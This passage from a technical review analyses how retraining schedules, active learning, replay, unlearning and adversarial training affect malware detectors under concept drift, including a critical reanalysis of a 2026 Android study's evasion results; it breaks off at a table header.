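The p-values are consistent with a calculation on 13 points, one for each gap from 0 to 12 years. At a gap of zero, RobustDrop is zero by definition, so that point strengthens the correlation without adding evidence. The last column assumes that this point had the lowest value of the 13. Without the zero-gap point, the p-value for dynamic features on the real device would be about 0.15.

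The longest gaps also come from the least reliable models. Only a model trained on 2008 apps can have a gap of 12 years, and only models from 2008 to 2010 can have gaps of ten years or more. The shortage of benign apps from 2008 and of malware from 2009 could explain part of the trend.

The AAF is a better measure of whether drift makes the attack itself more effective. For single-year models with static features, its median was 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on the real device, so in a typical test FGSM succeeded about as often on later apps as on apps from the training year. AA fell mainly because the models were misclassifying more apps even before any were altered. But in several cases, especially with static features and early training years, AA fell faster than ordinary accuracy, so drift may make some models easier to attack.

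### Results for the four schedules

The table compares cross-year deployment with the three retraining schedules. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered apps, and the other scores are for FGSM.

| Setting | Schedule | Training apps | Clean accuracy | AA | RobustDrop | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | Cross-year | 2,220 | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.105 | 0.222 |
| | Expanding window | 23,746 | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.036 | 0.256 |
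| | Size-matched | 3,668 | 0.805 | 0.539 | 0.068 | 0.288 |
| | Recent window | 8,414 | 0.807 | 0.508 | 0.105 | 0.298 |
| Real device, static | Cross-year | 3,747 | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.096 | 0.182 |
| | Expanding window | 25,386 | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.014 | 0.236 |
| | Size-matched | 3,747 | 0.865 | 0.642 | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| | Recent window | 12,646 | 0.860 | 0.530 | 0.068 | 0.278 |
| Emulator, dynamic | Cross-year | 2,220 | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.180 | 0.003 |
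| | Expanding window | 23,746 | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.227 | 0.031 |
| | Size-matched | 3,668 | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.234 | 0.026 |
| | Recent window | 8,414 | 0.634 | 0.604 | 0.202 | 0.029 |
| Real device, dynamic | Cross-year | 3,747 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| | Expanding window | 25,386 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.187 | 0.026 |
| | Size-matched | 3,747 | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.185 | 0.023 |
| | Recent window | 12,646 | 0.688 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.015 |

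With static features, retraining on the full history raised AA by 6.5 percentage points on the emulator and 1.9 on the real device, and clean accuracy by 2.0 and 1.3 points. With dynamic features, both measures fell by 9 to 16 points and RobustDrop increased, so these results do not support the claim of mitigation. The researchers acknowledge alongside the table that dynamic features "do not always improve", but they make the general claim in the abstract without this exception.

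They also write that retraining "attenuates attack success relative to cross-year deployment". But in the table, ASR is higher after retraining on the full history than for single-year models in all four settings. The median AAF is also higher, at 1.1 to 1.8 after retraining compared with 0.2 to 1.0 for single-year models. They describe the adversarial analysis as revised and the two control schedules as additions, so the sentence may date from a draft without this table. No newer version of the paper had appeared by early December 2026.

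### How much of the loss retraining recovered

The researchers calculate each schedule's RobustDrop from its own same-year baseline. The baseline for cross-year deployment is the AA of a model trained and tested on apps from one year. For expanding-window retraining, the baseline is the AA of a model trained on the whole history and tested on held-out apps from the latest year. A schedule can therefore get a smaller RobustDrop by doing better on later apps or by doing worse on apps from the baseline year.

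With static features on the real device, retraining on all past data recovered only 20% of the single-year models' loss under evasion, although RobustDrop fell by 85%, from 0.096 to 0.014. AA rose from 0.596 for cross-year deployment to 0.615 for the expanding window, a gain of 0.019 against the original loss of 0.096. The rest of the fall in RobustDrop came from a lower baseline. The baseline is the sum of AA and RobustDrop, and it was 0.692 for cross-year deployment but 0.629 for the expanding window.

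The table below makes both calculations for all the retraining schedules with static features.

| Setting | Schedule | Implied baseline AA | Recovery, own baseline | Recovery, cross-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Expanding window | 0.599 | 66% | 62% |
| | Size-matched | 0.607 | 35% | 39% |
| | Recent window | 0.613 | 0% | 10% |
| Real device | Expanding window | 0.629 | 85% | 20% |
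| | Size-matched | 0.678 | 63% | 48% |
| | Recent window | 0.598 | 29% | −69% |

The two baselines are almost equal on the emulator, so the choice between them hardly matters there. On the real device, the choice can reverse the result. The recent-window models had a smaller RobustDrop than the single-year models but classified fewer altered apps correctly, 53.0% against 59.6%. The cross-year baseline is better for deciding whether to retrain because it shows how much of the original resistance retraining restores.

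These percentages are rough because adding AA and RobustDrop gives the true baseline only if both are averages over the same tests, and at least some entries can't be. An attack can lower accuracy by at most the ASR, so average AA must be at least average clean accuracy minus average ASR. For cross-year deployment with dynamic features on the emulator, that minimum is 0.740, but the table lists an AA of 0.728. The entries are probably medians, which the paper also uses elsewhere. Medians needn't add up because each column's median can come from a different test.

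Even full recovery would leave the models vulnerable to evasion. By this arithmetic, single-year models tested on their own year with static features classified only 60% to 69% of altered apps correctly. Retraining on unaltered apps can at best undo the effect of age, so reducing the original weakness requires another method, such as adversarial training.

### Models years after their last update

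The published training-set sizes suggest that the table summarises all 78 combinations of a final training year from 2008 to 2019 and a later test year through 2020. If 70% of the final year's apps went into training and the rest were held out for the same-year baseline, the yearly counts from Sabbah and colleagues give median training-set sizes very close to the published ones.

| Schedule | Emulator, calculated | Emulator, published | Real device, calculated | Real device, published |
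|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 23,712 | 23,746 | 25,190 | 25,386 |
| Size-matched | 3,667 | 3,668 | 3,740 | 3,747 |
| Recent window | 8,326 | 8,414 | 12,502 | 12,646 |

If the scores cover the same 78 combinations, the median gap between the last training year and the test year is four years. A team that retrains every year would replace each model after one year, and only 12 of the 78 have a gap that short. Most of the results therefore apply to a team that trained once on its full history and then stopped updating. This probably makes annual retraining look less useful than it is. It also weakens the conclusion that some loss remains after retraining, because the researchers observed that loss mainly in test years long after the last training year.

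The same calculation suggests why the size-matched control doesn't seem to match on the emulator. Adding the 13 same-year tests to the cross-year results would lower the emulator median to 2,122 and leave the real-device median at 3,740, which are close to, but not exactly, the published 2,220 and 3,747. If this is right, the size match may have been correct in every comparison. But the cross-year row would include same-year tests, where single-year models do best, and the retraining rows would not. That would put retraining at a disadvantage throughout the table.

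### Why retrained models were fooled more often

ASR may have risen after retraining because the attack became stronger, not because the classifiers became easier to fool. The researchers trained a new surrogate for each training set, and one trained on 25,000 apps may approximate the classifiers better than one trained on 3,700. The results on real-device static features fit this explanation, since ASR was 0.236 with the full history, 0.188 with the size-matched sample and 0.182 with single-year models. On the emulator, however, the size-matched models had an ASR of 0.288, higher than with the full history. Testing every schedule against the same altered apps would separate the effect of a stronger attack from that of a weaker classifier.

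Class balance is another possible explanation. A program that labels every app as malware has an ASR of zero, because altering an app cannot change its label. Its AA equals the share of malware in the test data. The median share over the 78 combinations of training and test years is 84% on the real device and 73% on the emulator, so this program would have a higher AA than any schedule in the same partition.

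Single-year models from 2012 to 2014 probably tended to label apps as malware, while the benign apps from 2011 make expanding-window models more likely to label an app benign. That would raise the attack success rate and lower accuracy on later test years made up mostly of malware, even if the retrained model separated the two classes better.

The fall in accuracy with dynamic features is therefore hard to interpret. Macro F1 would help, but the control table doesn't include it. The researchers write that both accuracy and macro F1 were consistently higher with the expanding window than with cross-year deployment, but their table shows that accuracy with dynamic features was lower.

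Another experiment on the same dataset gave mixed results. Sabbah, Kharma and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Adaptation Using Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning In Android Malware Detection*, trained a neural network on apps from 2008 to 2010 and then updated its last layers each year. They tested each update on other apps from the same year and repeated the experiment with six random seeds. With dynamic features (system calls) from the real device, updating lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recall, in all six runs, from a mean of 0.607 to 0.537. But it raised macro F1 in all six, from a mean of 0.381 to 0.428. Each update used only the latest year's apps, so the experiment did not test pooling old data with new. It does show that whether updating on system calls appears to help can depend on the measure used.

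### Testing the outdated-data explanation

The researchers suggest that old apps in the training pool are why retraining on an expanding window does not fully restore resistance to evasion. If they are right, a model trained only on the latest three years should resist evasion better.

With static features, the model trained on the recent window resisted evasion less well than the one trained on the full history. Its AA was 0.508 versus 0.563 on the emulator and 0.530 versus 0.615 on the real device, and its ASR was higher. With dynamic features, the recent-window model had the higher AA, by 3.2 points on the emulator and 0.9 on the real device. This agrees with the explanation, but the attack barely affected the dynamic-feature models, so the difference mostly reflects their ordinary accuracy.

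With static features, covering more years seems to have mattered more than having more apps. The size-matched sample had fewer than half as many apps as the recent window, yet its AA was 3.1 points higher on the emulator and 11.2 points higher on the real device, so the recent window's smaller size doesn't explain its poor results. On the real device, the size-matched sample also beat the full history by 2.7 points.

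The size-matched schedule controls only for the number of apps. Its random sample contains old and new apps in about the same proportions as the full history, so an outdated pattern would be just as common in both, and comparing them doesn't test the effect of outdated data. With static features, the size-matched models' AA was about four points higher than the single-year models' on both the emulator and the real device, so a larger training set can't be the only reason for the improvement.

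The recent-window comparison is also weaker than it looks. KronoDroid starts in 2008, so a three-year window ending in 2008, 2009 or 2010 contains the entire history. Models trained through those years account for 33 of the 78 combinations. Models trained through 2011 account for another nine, and their window leaves out only the 2008 apps, about 3% or 4% of the training data. The two schedules differ substantially only in the remaining 36 combinations.

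Once the training data reach 2014, the recent window no longer includes the many benign apps from 2011. The recent-window models may have done badly because they were trained on too few benign apps, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of the data's age. Outdated patterns could still be causing errors in the full-history models, hidden by the benefit of better class balance.

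### One random seed and no working apps

The researchers ran everything with a single random seed, 42. Repeated runs by Sabbah, Kharma and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the seed could matter. With static features, changing only the seed made the balanced accuracy of their unchanged model range from 0.639 to 0.709 on the emulator and from 0.667 to 0.713 on the real device. The results in the control table should be steadier than that because they pool seven classifiers and many test years. The 1.9-point rise in AA on the real device is still small enough that another seed might erase it, but the 6.5-point rise on the emulator is more convincing.

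The researchers changed rows in a table of features rather than building altered apps, so an app matching a changed row might not install or run. Malware that loses its permission to send text messages, for example, can no longer text premium-rate numbers, so some of FGSM's successes may be useless to an attacker. But a real attacker isn't limited to nine static features or to one extra system call of each kind, and could try many versions against the actual detector. The measured success rates could therefore be higher or lower than those of real attacks, and the ranking of the schedules might also change.

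## Training on less than the whole history

A detector can get most of the benefit of retraining without using every past app. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023) retrained three detectors every quarter for seven years. On average, detectors trained on only the latest 1,000 apps scored within about a point of those trained on the full history. But a much shorter window did far worse, and malware that has disappeared can return. A team therefore has to decide which old apps to keep, how much weight to give them and how many new ones to label.

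### Recent windows and age-based weights

Training on a fixed window of recent data keeps training time roughly constant over the years. But the model loses any pattern that appeared only in the discarded apps, and every new app still needs a label.

In *The Effect of Training Set Timeframe on Future Performance*, Galen and Steele (2021) compared training windows of different lengths on 50,123 Windows programs first seen between 2012 and 2018. They tested random forests on seven successive groups of 5,000 programs. For each group, they trained one forest on the preceding 10,000 programs, one on the preceding 15,000 and one on all earlier programs.

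Models trained on shorter histories tended to have higher recall, while those trained on longer histories tended to have higher precision. Precision stayed near 0.96 with the full history. This suggests that the full-history model flagged fewer programs, and a team could get a similar effect by raising the decision threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) does not depend on the threshold, because it measures how well a model ranks malware above benign programs. The full-history model had the lowest ROC AUC in three of the last four test groups, when its training history was longest. Accuracy results were mixed, and a pause in malware collection in 2016 changed the proportion of malware in some later groups.

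Age-based weights reduce the influence of old apps gradually. If an app is $a$ years old and the chosen half-life is $h$ years, its weight is

$$w(a)=2^{-a/h}$$

Training then minimises the weighted average error. With a half-life of one year, a three-year-old app counts one-eighth as much as a new one. In the permission example, with 10,000 old apps and 1,000 new ones, the model would switch to the correct label once each old app counted less than 7.5% as much as a new one, which happens when the old apps are about 3.7 years old.

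Halving each app's weight for every year of its age would cut the 2011 apps' share of the benign weight from 69% to 11% in KronoDroid's real-device data as of the end of 2018. It would also raise malware's share of the total weight from 55% to 83%, close to the 84% among apps from 2018. A team that wants to favor newer apps without changing the class balance would have to rebalance the classes afterwards.

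Weighting also makes the model's estimates noisier. By a common measure, the effective sample size $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 32,984 benign apps in the example would be equivalent to about 2,700 equally weighted ones. Weighting saves no storage, labelling or training time, but old examples of a pattern that returns still have some influence on the model, whereas a window would have removed them.

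### Seven years of quarterly retraining

Molina-Coronado and colleagues tested recent windows, but not age-based weights, on Drebin, DroidDet and MaMaDroid. DroidDet applies an ensemble of decision trees to permissions, intent filters and calls to Android's programming interfaces (API calls). MaMaDroid records how often a call to one software package follows a call to another, and classifies apps with a random forest.

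Each detector was trained on 1,200 benign apps and 1,200 malware samples from 2012, then tested on each quarter from 2013 to 2019, with 300 benign apps and 30 malware samples per quarter. Compared with leaving the models unchanged, retraining every quarter on all the data improved balanced accuracy by 23% for Drebin, 15% for DroidDet and 16% for MaMaDroid.

The table gives the average score over the 28 quarters. The last six rows use methods that choose which new apps to label.

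| Training data | New apps labelled | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Last 2,000 apps | 100% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Last 1,000 apps | 100% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Last 100 apps | 30% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Cluster-based selection | 70% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| HCC selection | 70% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
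| Uncertainty sampling | 70% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Cluster-based selection | 15% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| HCC selection | 15% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 15% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The last 1,000 apps cover about nine months and the last 2,000 about eighteen. Training on either window worked almost as well as training on the full history, which contains many more apps.

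Most of the malware in the full history was old. By the last retraining, 60% of the 2,010 malware samples were from 2012, compared with 13% of the benign apps. The team discarded benign apps at random until the classes were equal in size, but this would not have removed the age difference between them, so a model could have used age as a clue to malware. Either this did little harm or the greater variety of malware made up for it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

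Only about nine in every 100 consecutive new apps are malware. If the team balanced the classes after selecting each window, as the labelling figures imply, the models given the last 100 apps trained on only about 18 of them, and those given the last 1,000 trained on about 180. The poor result for the 100-app window therefore probably has more to do with the small number of training apps than with the lack of older ones.

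Small test samples limit the comparison too. One missed malware sample lowers a quarter's score by 1.7 points. For a detector that catches 80% of malware and clears 90% of benign apps, the seven-year average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A one-point difference between schedules is too small to rank them reliably.

### Keeping a varied selection

Cluster-based selection had the highest mean score. It tries to keep examples of every kind of app while discarding near-copies, in these steps:

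1. Describe each app by the frequencies of its API calls, and go through the 2012 training apps in date order.
2. Put each app in the nearest cluster if it lies within a distance of 0.01 from the cluster's representative, which is the first app placed there. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
3. Calculate the average number of apps per cluster, which was two in this experiment, and keep only that many of the newest apps in each.
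4. Each quarter, place the new apps by the same rule. In a full cluster, a new app replaces the oldest one.
5. Find the clusters whose representatives are farthest, on average, from the others. Label those representatives, up to the labelling budget, and give the other apps in each cluster the same label.
6. Add the newest two apps from each labelled cluster to the previous training set, balance the classes and retrain.

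Copying labels within clusters saved work and gave the wrong label to only 0.05% of apps. The method leaves many near-copies out of the training set but never removes an app once it is added, so the set keeps growing. Molina-Coronado and colleagues suggest selective forgetting as future work.

The advantage over the full history came entirely from MaMaDroid, whose score rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Drebin did equally well with either training set, and DroidDet did slightly worse with the selection. The selection may suit MaMaDroid particularly well because both the clustering and MaMaDroid represent apps by their API calls. With 45% of the new apps labelled, cluster-based selection had a mean score of 0.80, the same as the full history.

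### Retraining when drift appears

Molina-Coronado and colleagues also tried retraining only after a drop in performance. They used the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up how far recent scores fall below the earlier average. If $A_n$ is the score in quarter $n$ and $\bar A_{n-1}$ is the average of the previous scores, then

$$C_n=\min\left(0,\;C_{n-1}+A_n-\bar A_{n-1}\right)$$

The team retrained when the sum $C_n$ fell below −0.02, then restarted the test. If a detector scores 0.85 for five quarters, then 0.84 and 0.835, $C_n$ reaches −0.01 after the first drop and about −0.023 after the second, which triggers retraining. With 30 malware samples per quarter, two extra misses in one quarter are enough to trigger retraining, so chance probably caused some of the alarms.

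With all past data, retraining only after an alarm reduced retrainings from 28 to seven or eight per detector, and the mean score fell from 0.80 to 0.77. This mainly saves training time, because the test still needs labels to calculate each quarter's score. A team would need fewer labels if it scored only a small random sample, but the alarms would then be even less reliable.

The test can also miss a model that is poor from the start. When MaMaDroid trained on only the last 100 apps, the test triggered one retraining in seven years and the average score was 0.52, barely better than guessing. After an update, the test compares new scores only with those of the updated model, so it doesn't detect a model that is consistently bad.

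Detectors that compare features need no labels, but they can miss drift or raise too many alarms. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. In the Alibaba data, one detector found no drift, and ROC AUC was at least 4 points lower than with the other retraining schedules. In the Google data, the other two detectors raised so many alarms that they used more energy than retraining every day.

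A well-chosen drift detector reduced the Alibaba model's energy use over a month from 191 to 107 kilojoules. But 191 kilojoules is only about 0.05 kilowatt-hours, so labelling costs matter far more for a model this small. Training on a recent window instead of the full history cut energy use by up to 25% and changed ROC AUC by at most about 1.5 points in either direction.

Some drift-triggered schedules, such as the one Ceschin and colleagues used, also discard old data after an alarm. A false alarm then triggers an unnecessary round of training and also leaves the new model with less data to learn from.

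### Labelling a small share of new apps

Active learning reduces labelling work, but the choice of apps to label matters. In their 2026 experiments, Minnei and colleagues varied the share of new apps they labelled. The table gives F1 at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Data and selection method | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, random | 78.5% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
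| Android, CoreSet | 79.9% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 83.2% |
| Android, BADGE | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Windows, random | 76.7% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Windows, CoreSet | 64.8% | 64.8% | 74.1% | 82.1% |
| Windows, BADGE | 78.3% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

The Android rows are for the linear model (80.0% without retraining, 85.4% with every new app labelled), and the Windows rows are for the random forest (66.3% and 91.4%, respectively).

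CoreSet repeatedly picks the sample farthest from those already chosen. It did worse than random selection on Windows at every budget, probably because many distant samples are outliers that reveal little about the rest. BADGE selects for both variety and uncertainty. It represents each sample by how training on it would change the model if the model's prediction were correct, then chooses samples that would change the model in different ways. On Android, labelling 5% of the new apps with BADGE came within half a point of labelling them all.

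Pseudo-labelling reduces manual labelling by adding the model's own confident predictions to the training data as if they were correct labels. When Minnei and colleagues used only pseudo-labels, none of their models did better than without retraining. On Windows, the best F1 with pseudo-labels alone was 60.9%, compared with 66.3% without retraining. Pseudo-labels helped when the team also labelled a carefully chosen 1% or 2% of new samples.

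*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) achieved better results with pseudo-labels alone. On Android apps with Drebin features, the method raised average monthly F1 for gradient boosting from 44.9% to 57.1%. On APIGraph, it raised F1 from 66.5% to 73.2%. The method requires more confidence to label an app benign than to label it malware, because new malware often looks partly benign. It also trains on modified and blended copies of the apps to make the model less overconfident.

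How long each method keeps its pseudo-labels may help explain the difference. Minnei and colleagues added them permanently, so every mistake stayed in the training set. Alam and colleagues seem to have kept the original labelled data but replaced the pseudo-labels each month. If so, mistakes would not have accumulated.

A few real labels still helped much more. Alam and colleagues added 50 labelled apps a month to the training data, about 4% of the new apps in the Drebin-feature test and 2% in APIGraph.

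| Gradient boosting model | F1, Drebin features | F1, APIGraph |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random apps labelled | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 50 most uncertain apps labelled | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| 50 most uncertain apps labelled, plus pseudo-labels | 81.7% | 89.4% |

These scores are higher than the 68.3% and 85.5% of a reference model that retrained with correct labels for all the new apps. The models differed in more than the number of labels, so the comparison doesn't show that extra labels are harmful. Active learning kept every labelled app, while the reference model may have discarded each month's apps after one update, like the pseudo-labelling method. The team also tuned the active-learning models separately.

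Pseudo-labelling takes more computing. Training time for gradient boosting on the Drebin features rose from 90 seconds to 23 minutes, though a three- to fivefold increase was more typical. For most teams, that would still cost less than paying analysts to label thousands of apps.

### Returning malware and replay

The main security risk of discarding old samples is that attackers can reuse old malware the detector no longer recognises instead of writing something new (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022, *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*). Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that malware often faded and then resurfaced, and that in most quarters the majority behaved like malware they had already seen.

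Updating an existing neural network on new samples is faster than training from scratch, but it changes weights that the network needs to recognise old samples. The network can therefore lose its ability to recognise old malware, even if the team keeps the files. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Replay reduces it by mixing some old samples into each update.

Rahman and colleagues tested replay on EMBER2018, updating a neural network each month of 2018. They mixed in a random share of the stored data and measured average accuracy on the data seen so far.

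| Old data replayed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| All | 96.4% |

Replaying 20% of the old samples halved the training time, and replaying 50% cut it by 35%. The 1.4-point loss of accuracy with 20% replay means about 39% more mistakes, because the error rate is 5.0% instead of 3.6%. Even with 20% replay, most of the training set can be old. If every month supplied the same number of samples, old samples would outnumber new ones by more than two to one in December.

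More elaborate methods did worse. Rahman and colleagues tested ten of them on separating malware from benign programs, including several that generate artificial old samples or limit changes to important weights. None scored above 93.4% in the main experiment, where updating the model without protection against forgetting scored 93.1%. *MADAR* (2025) describes a later replay method that tries to choose old samples that represent the variety within malware families. It reports much better results than earlier continual-learning methods on large Windows and Android datasets.

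In *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, Sanders and Harang (2023) used a larger Windows dataset, with about four million training samples a month. They trained a neural network on five months of data, updated it in each of the next four months and kept the last three to test it on future samples. Replay worked best when they added old samples to the new ones, and much less well when they replaced half of the new samples with old ones.

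They also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change weights that mattered for old data. If $L_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the loss on new samples, the update minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\mathrm{old}})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates its importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC alone helped only a little. Combined with enough replay to double the number of samples in each update, it nearly matched a model trained from scratch on all nine months. Each pass through the data covered about eight million samples instead of 36 million, though calculating $F_i$ took some extra time.

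In both replay studies, a model's score depends a good deal on how well it still classifies old samples. Sanders and Harang averaged ROC AUC over all twelve months, nine of which the final model had already trained on. This favours keeping old data more than a test on the next month's malware would. But old malware keeps circulating, so a test that leaves it out would understate the harm of forgetting.

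Forgetting also varies by dataset. Alam and colleagues tested their final models on the first year of test apps. On the Drebin features, these models did worse than the ones in use at the time, but on APIGraph, the final neural network did better than its earlier versions. Leaving the original training data out of gradient boosting updates lowered F1 by 1.8 points on the Drebin features over the first year and by 4.0 points on APIGraph over 18 months.

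### Removing old samples by unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove old samples' influence from a trained model, so that a team can move the training window forward without retraining from scratch. In *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues (2026) divide the data into equal chunks. When a new chunk arrives, they estimate how the oldest chunk in the window affected the model's weights, reverse that effect and train on the new chunk.

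Suppose the window has $L$ chunks of $m$ samples and the model has $p$ weights. Retraining makes $E$ passes through the window, while the update makes $e$ passes through the new chunk. The unlearning step also needs $i$ rounds of calculation on $k$ samples. The approximate costs are

$$C_{\mathrm{retrain}}=LmEp,\qquad C_{\mathrm{unlearn}}=\big((1+e)m+ki\big)p$$

Unlearning takes the same amount of computation regardless of the window's length, so it can save the most when the window is long. But errors can build up over repeated updates. If each update moves the weights by at most $\delta$ from where full retraining would put them, the bound on the extra loss after $L$ updates is proportional to $(L\delta)^2$. Doubling the window quadruples the bound, and Woźniak and colleagues recommend occasional full retraining for long windows. Their proof assumes a convex loss, which a deep neural network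 doesn't have.

Unlearning took about a third as long as retraining in tests on images of digits and clothing. The unlearning model recovered faster than the retrained model when the drift came from adding noise to digit images or removing it. It recovered more slowly when the clothing types in each category changed, in one case taking 47 chunks compared with 13 for the retrained model.

This result is discouraging for malware detection because forgetting helps most when the correct labels change, as they did in the clothing test. The method also needs gradients, so it would not work on random forests.

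### When each choice works best

For a detector that trains quickly, labels are usually the main constraint. In the experiments by Alam and colleagues, an ordinary random forest took between 12 and 112 seconds to train, so replay or unlearning would save little time. A drift trigger that needs labels would not help much either. Under these conditions, active learning on a growing labelled set did best, provided it selected apps the classifier was uncertain about. Pseudo-labels could also help when the labelling budget was very small.

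If a team already has reliable labels for every new app, training on a recent window is simple and often accurate enough. This worked well in Molina-Coronado and colleagues' test once the window covered about nine months, but another dataset may need a different length. Weighting samples by age could be worth trying if old patterns return occasionally. The case for keeping varied old samples is stronger if those patterns return often, or if attackers could exploit the detector's failure to recognize them.

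Replay makes most sense for large neural networks, where training from scratch on millions of files takes a lot of compute and updating on new files alone causes forgetting. Less evidence supports unlearning, especially for handling changes in the correct labels.

All of these comparisons measure performance on unaltered samples. A training window that preserves accuracy on those samples may still make a detector easier to evade with altered ones, as the three-year window did with static features in the 2026 Android study.

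## Combining drift updates with training against evasion

Retraining on new apps helps a detector recognise recent malware, but few of those apps may have been altered to evade it. All the retraining schedules in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* used unaltered apps, and with static features, even the best schedule produced models that misclassified more than a third of altered apps. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled altered samples to the training data, can reduce evasion much further. But it protects mainly against the kinds of alteration used in training, and some of that protection disappears if a team later updates the detector with only unaltered apps.

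### Two training objectives

Ordinary training chooses the model parameters $\phi$ that minimise the expected loss on samples as they arrive. If $D$ is the distribution of the training data and $f_\phi$ the classifier, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\phi(x),y)\big]$$

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, give the standard objective for adversarial training, which replaces each sample with its worst permitted alteration:

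$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}L(f_\phi(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations of $x$. For malware, these must leave the program working, which usually means adding to it without removing anything. The label $y$ stays the same because the altered program is still malicious. Finding the exact maximum is rarely feasible, so in practice a team attacks its own model, adds the altered programs that evade it to the training data as malware, retrains and repeats.

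A small example shows why the two objectives lead to different models. Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 0. A malware sample scores 3, and three features common in benign apps each have a weight of −1.5. Adding all three to the malware lowers its score to −1.5, so it passes as benign. If the three weights were each −0.9, the altered sample would score 0.3 and the detector would catch it.

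However, the change can cause false alarms. A benign app with one suspicious permission worth 2 points and two of the benign features used to score −1. It now scores 0.2, so it is wrongly flagged as malware. Nothing in ordinary retraining favors weights that produce this error unless the new data contains altered malware.

Collecting new apps updates $D$ but not $\Delta$. A detector hardened once can therefore go out of date both because malware changes and because attackers find new ways to alter it.

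### Whether drift and alterations compound

Drift causes a frozen detector to miss more malware, so an attacker's alterations to malicious traffic might do more or less damage to it than to a new one. Apruzzese and colleagues studied this with traffic from an organisation with more than 300 hosts, comparing altered malicious packets with the same packets unaltered. Their attacker controls infected machines on the network but can't see the detector or its output, so doesn't know that drift has weakened it. The alterations helped this attacker overall, but some made the packets easier to detect.

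A revised version of *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks* (2023) discusses this result. The attacker adds random padding and gets no feedback, so a change isn't guaranteed to help with evasion. The paper also notes that the effect varies a good deal between learning algorithms. Drift and alteration don't reliably compound for an attacker with so little information.

Drift and evasion seem to compound for an attacker who can test changes. REPLICANT, the attack McFadden and colleagues developed, uses reinforcement learning to choose which pieces of benign code to add to malware. It trains on a stand-in detector, then gets up to 20 attempts per sample against the real one, which returns only a label. Its success rate, averaged over seven kinds of detector and three feature sets, was 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% on malware from the next year, 89.4%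 after two years and 95.4% after three.

These figures cover only malware that every detector caught in its unaltered form, so ordinary misses don't explain the increase. The later malware that a detector still catches may be closer to the decision threshold, so smaller changes are enough to evade detection. The three-year figure can come only from detectors trained on 2021 apps, because the data end in 2024.

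The 2026 Android study found almost no such increase for single-year models with static features, perhaps because its attack used one fixed list of changes and tried only once.

### Retraining as a moving target

Retraining might still hinder attackers by changing the model they have studied. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks* tested this with three network intrusion detectors, two neural networks and a support vector machine. The researchers retrained each model daily on a random sample of traffic from all the days so far, which resembles a size-matched expanding window. They then attacked the retrained models with full knowledge of their parameters.

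Attacks based on the current model lowered accuracy sharply, most of all for the support vector machine. When the attacker's knowledge was a day old, all three models scored above 90% on accuracy and F1, although none had trained on altered samples. This result covers only out-of-date attacks, and an attacker who obtained the new parameters each day might do as well as before.

Changing the training data gave Android detectors less protection. McFadden and colleagues altered malware until it evaded one detector, then submitted it unchanged to a second detector of the same design. About 59.4% of it evaded the second detector, whether that detector had trained on other apps from the same year or on apps from a different year. When the attacker could test changes on the second detector, 96.6% evaded it in both cases.

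### Updating hardened Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues also measured what happens when a team hardens a detector against evasion and then keeps it up to date. They used Hypercube, a set of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024 that Chow and colleagues designed to avoid the biases of older collections. About 10% of the apps are malware. McFadden and colleagues trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tracked them over the later years, using ten random seeds.

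Each of the 15 rounds of hardening involved training a new attacker against the detector, adding the altered malware to the training set and retraining the detector. The drift updates used active learning, with labels for the 400 apps each month that the detector was least certain about. This was less than a tenth of an average month's apps.

They compared five combinations. The last, robust active learning, adds a round of hardening to every monthly update, so the new training data include both the labelled apps and altered versions of the newly collected malware.

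| Training | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
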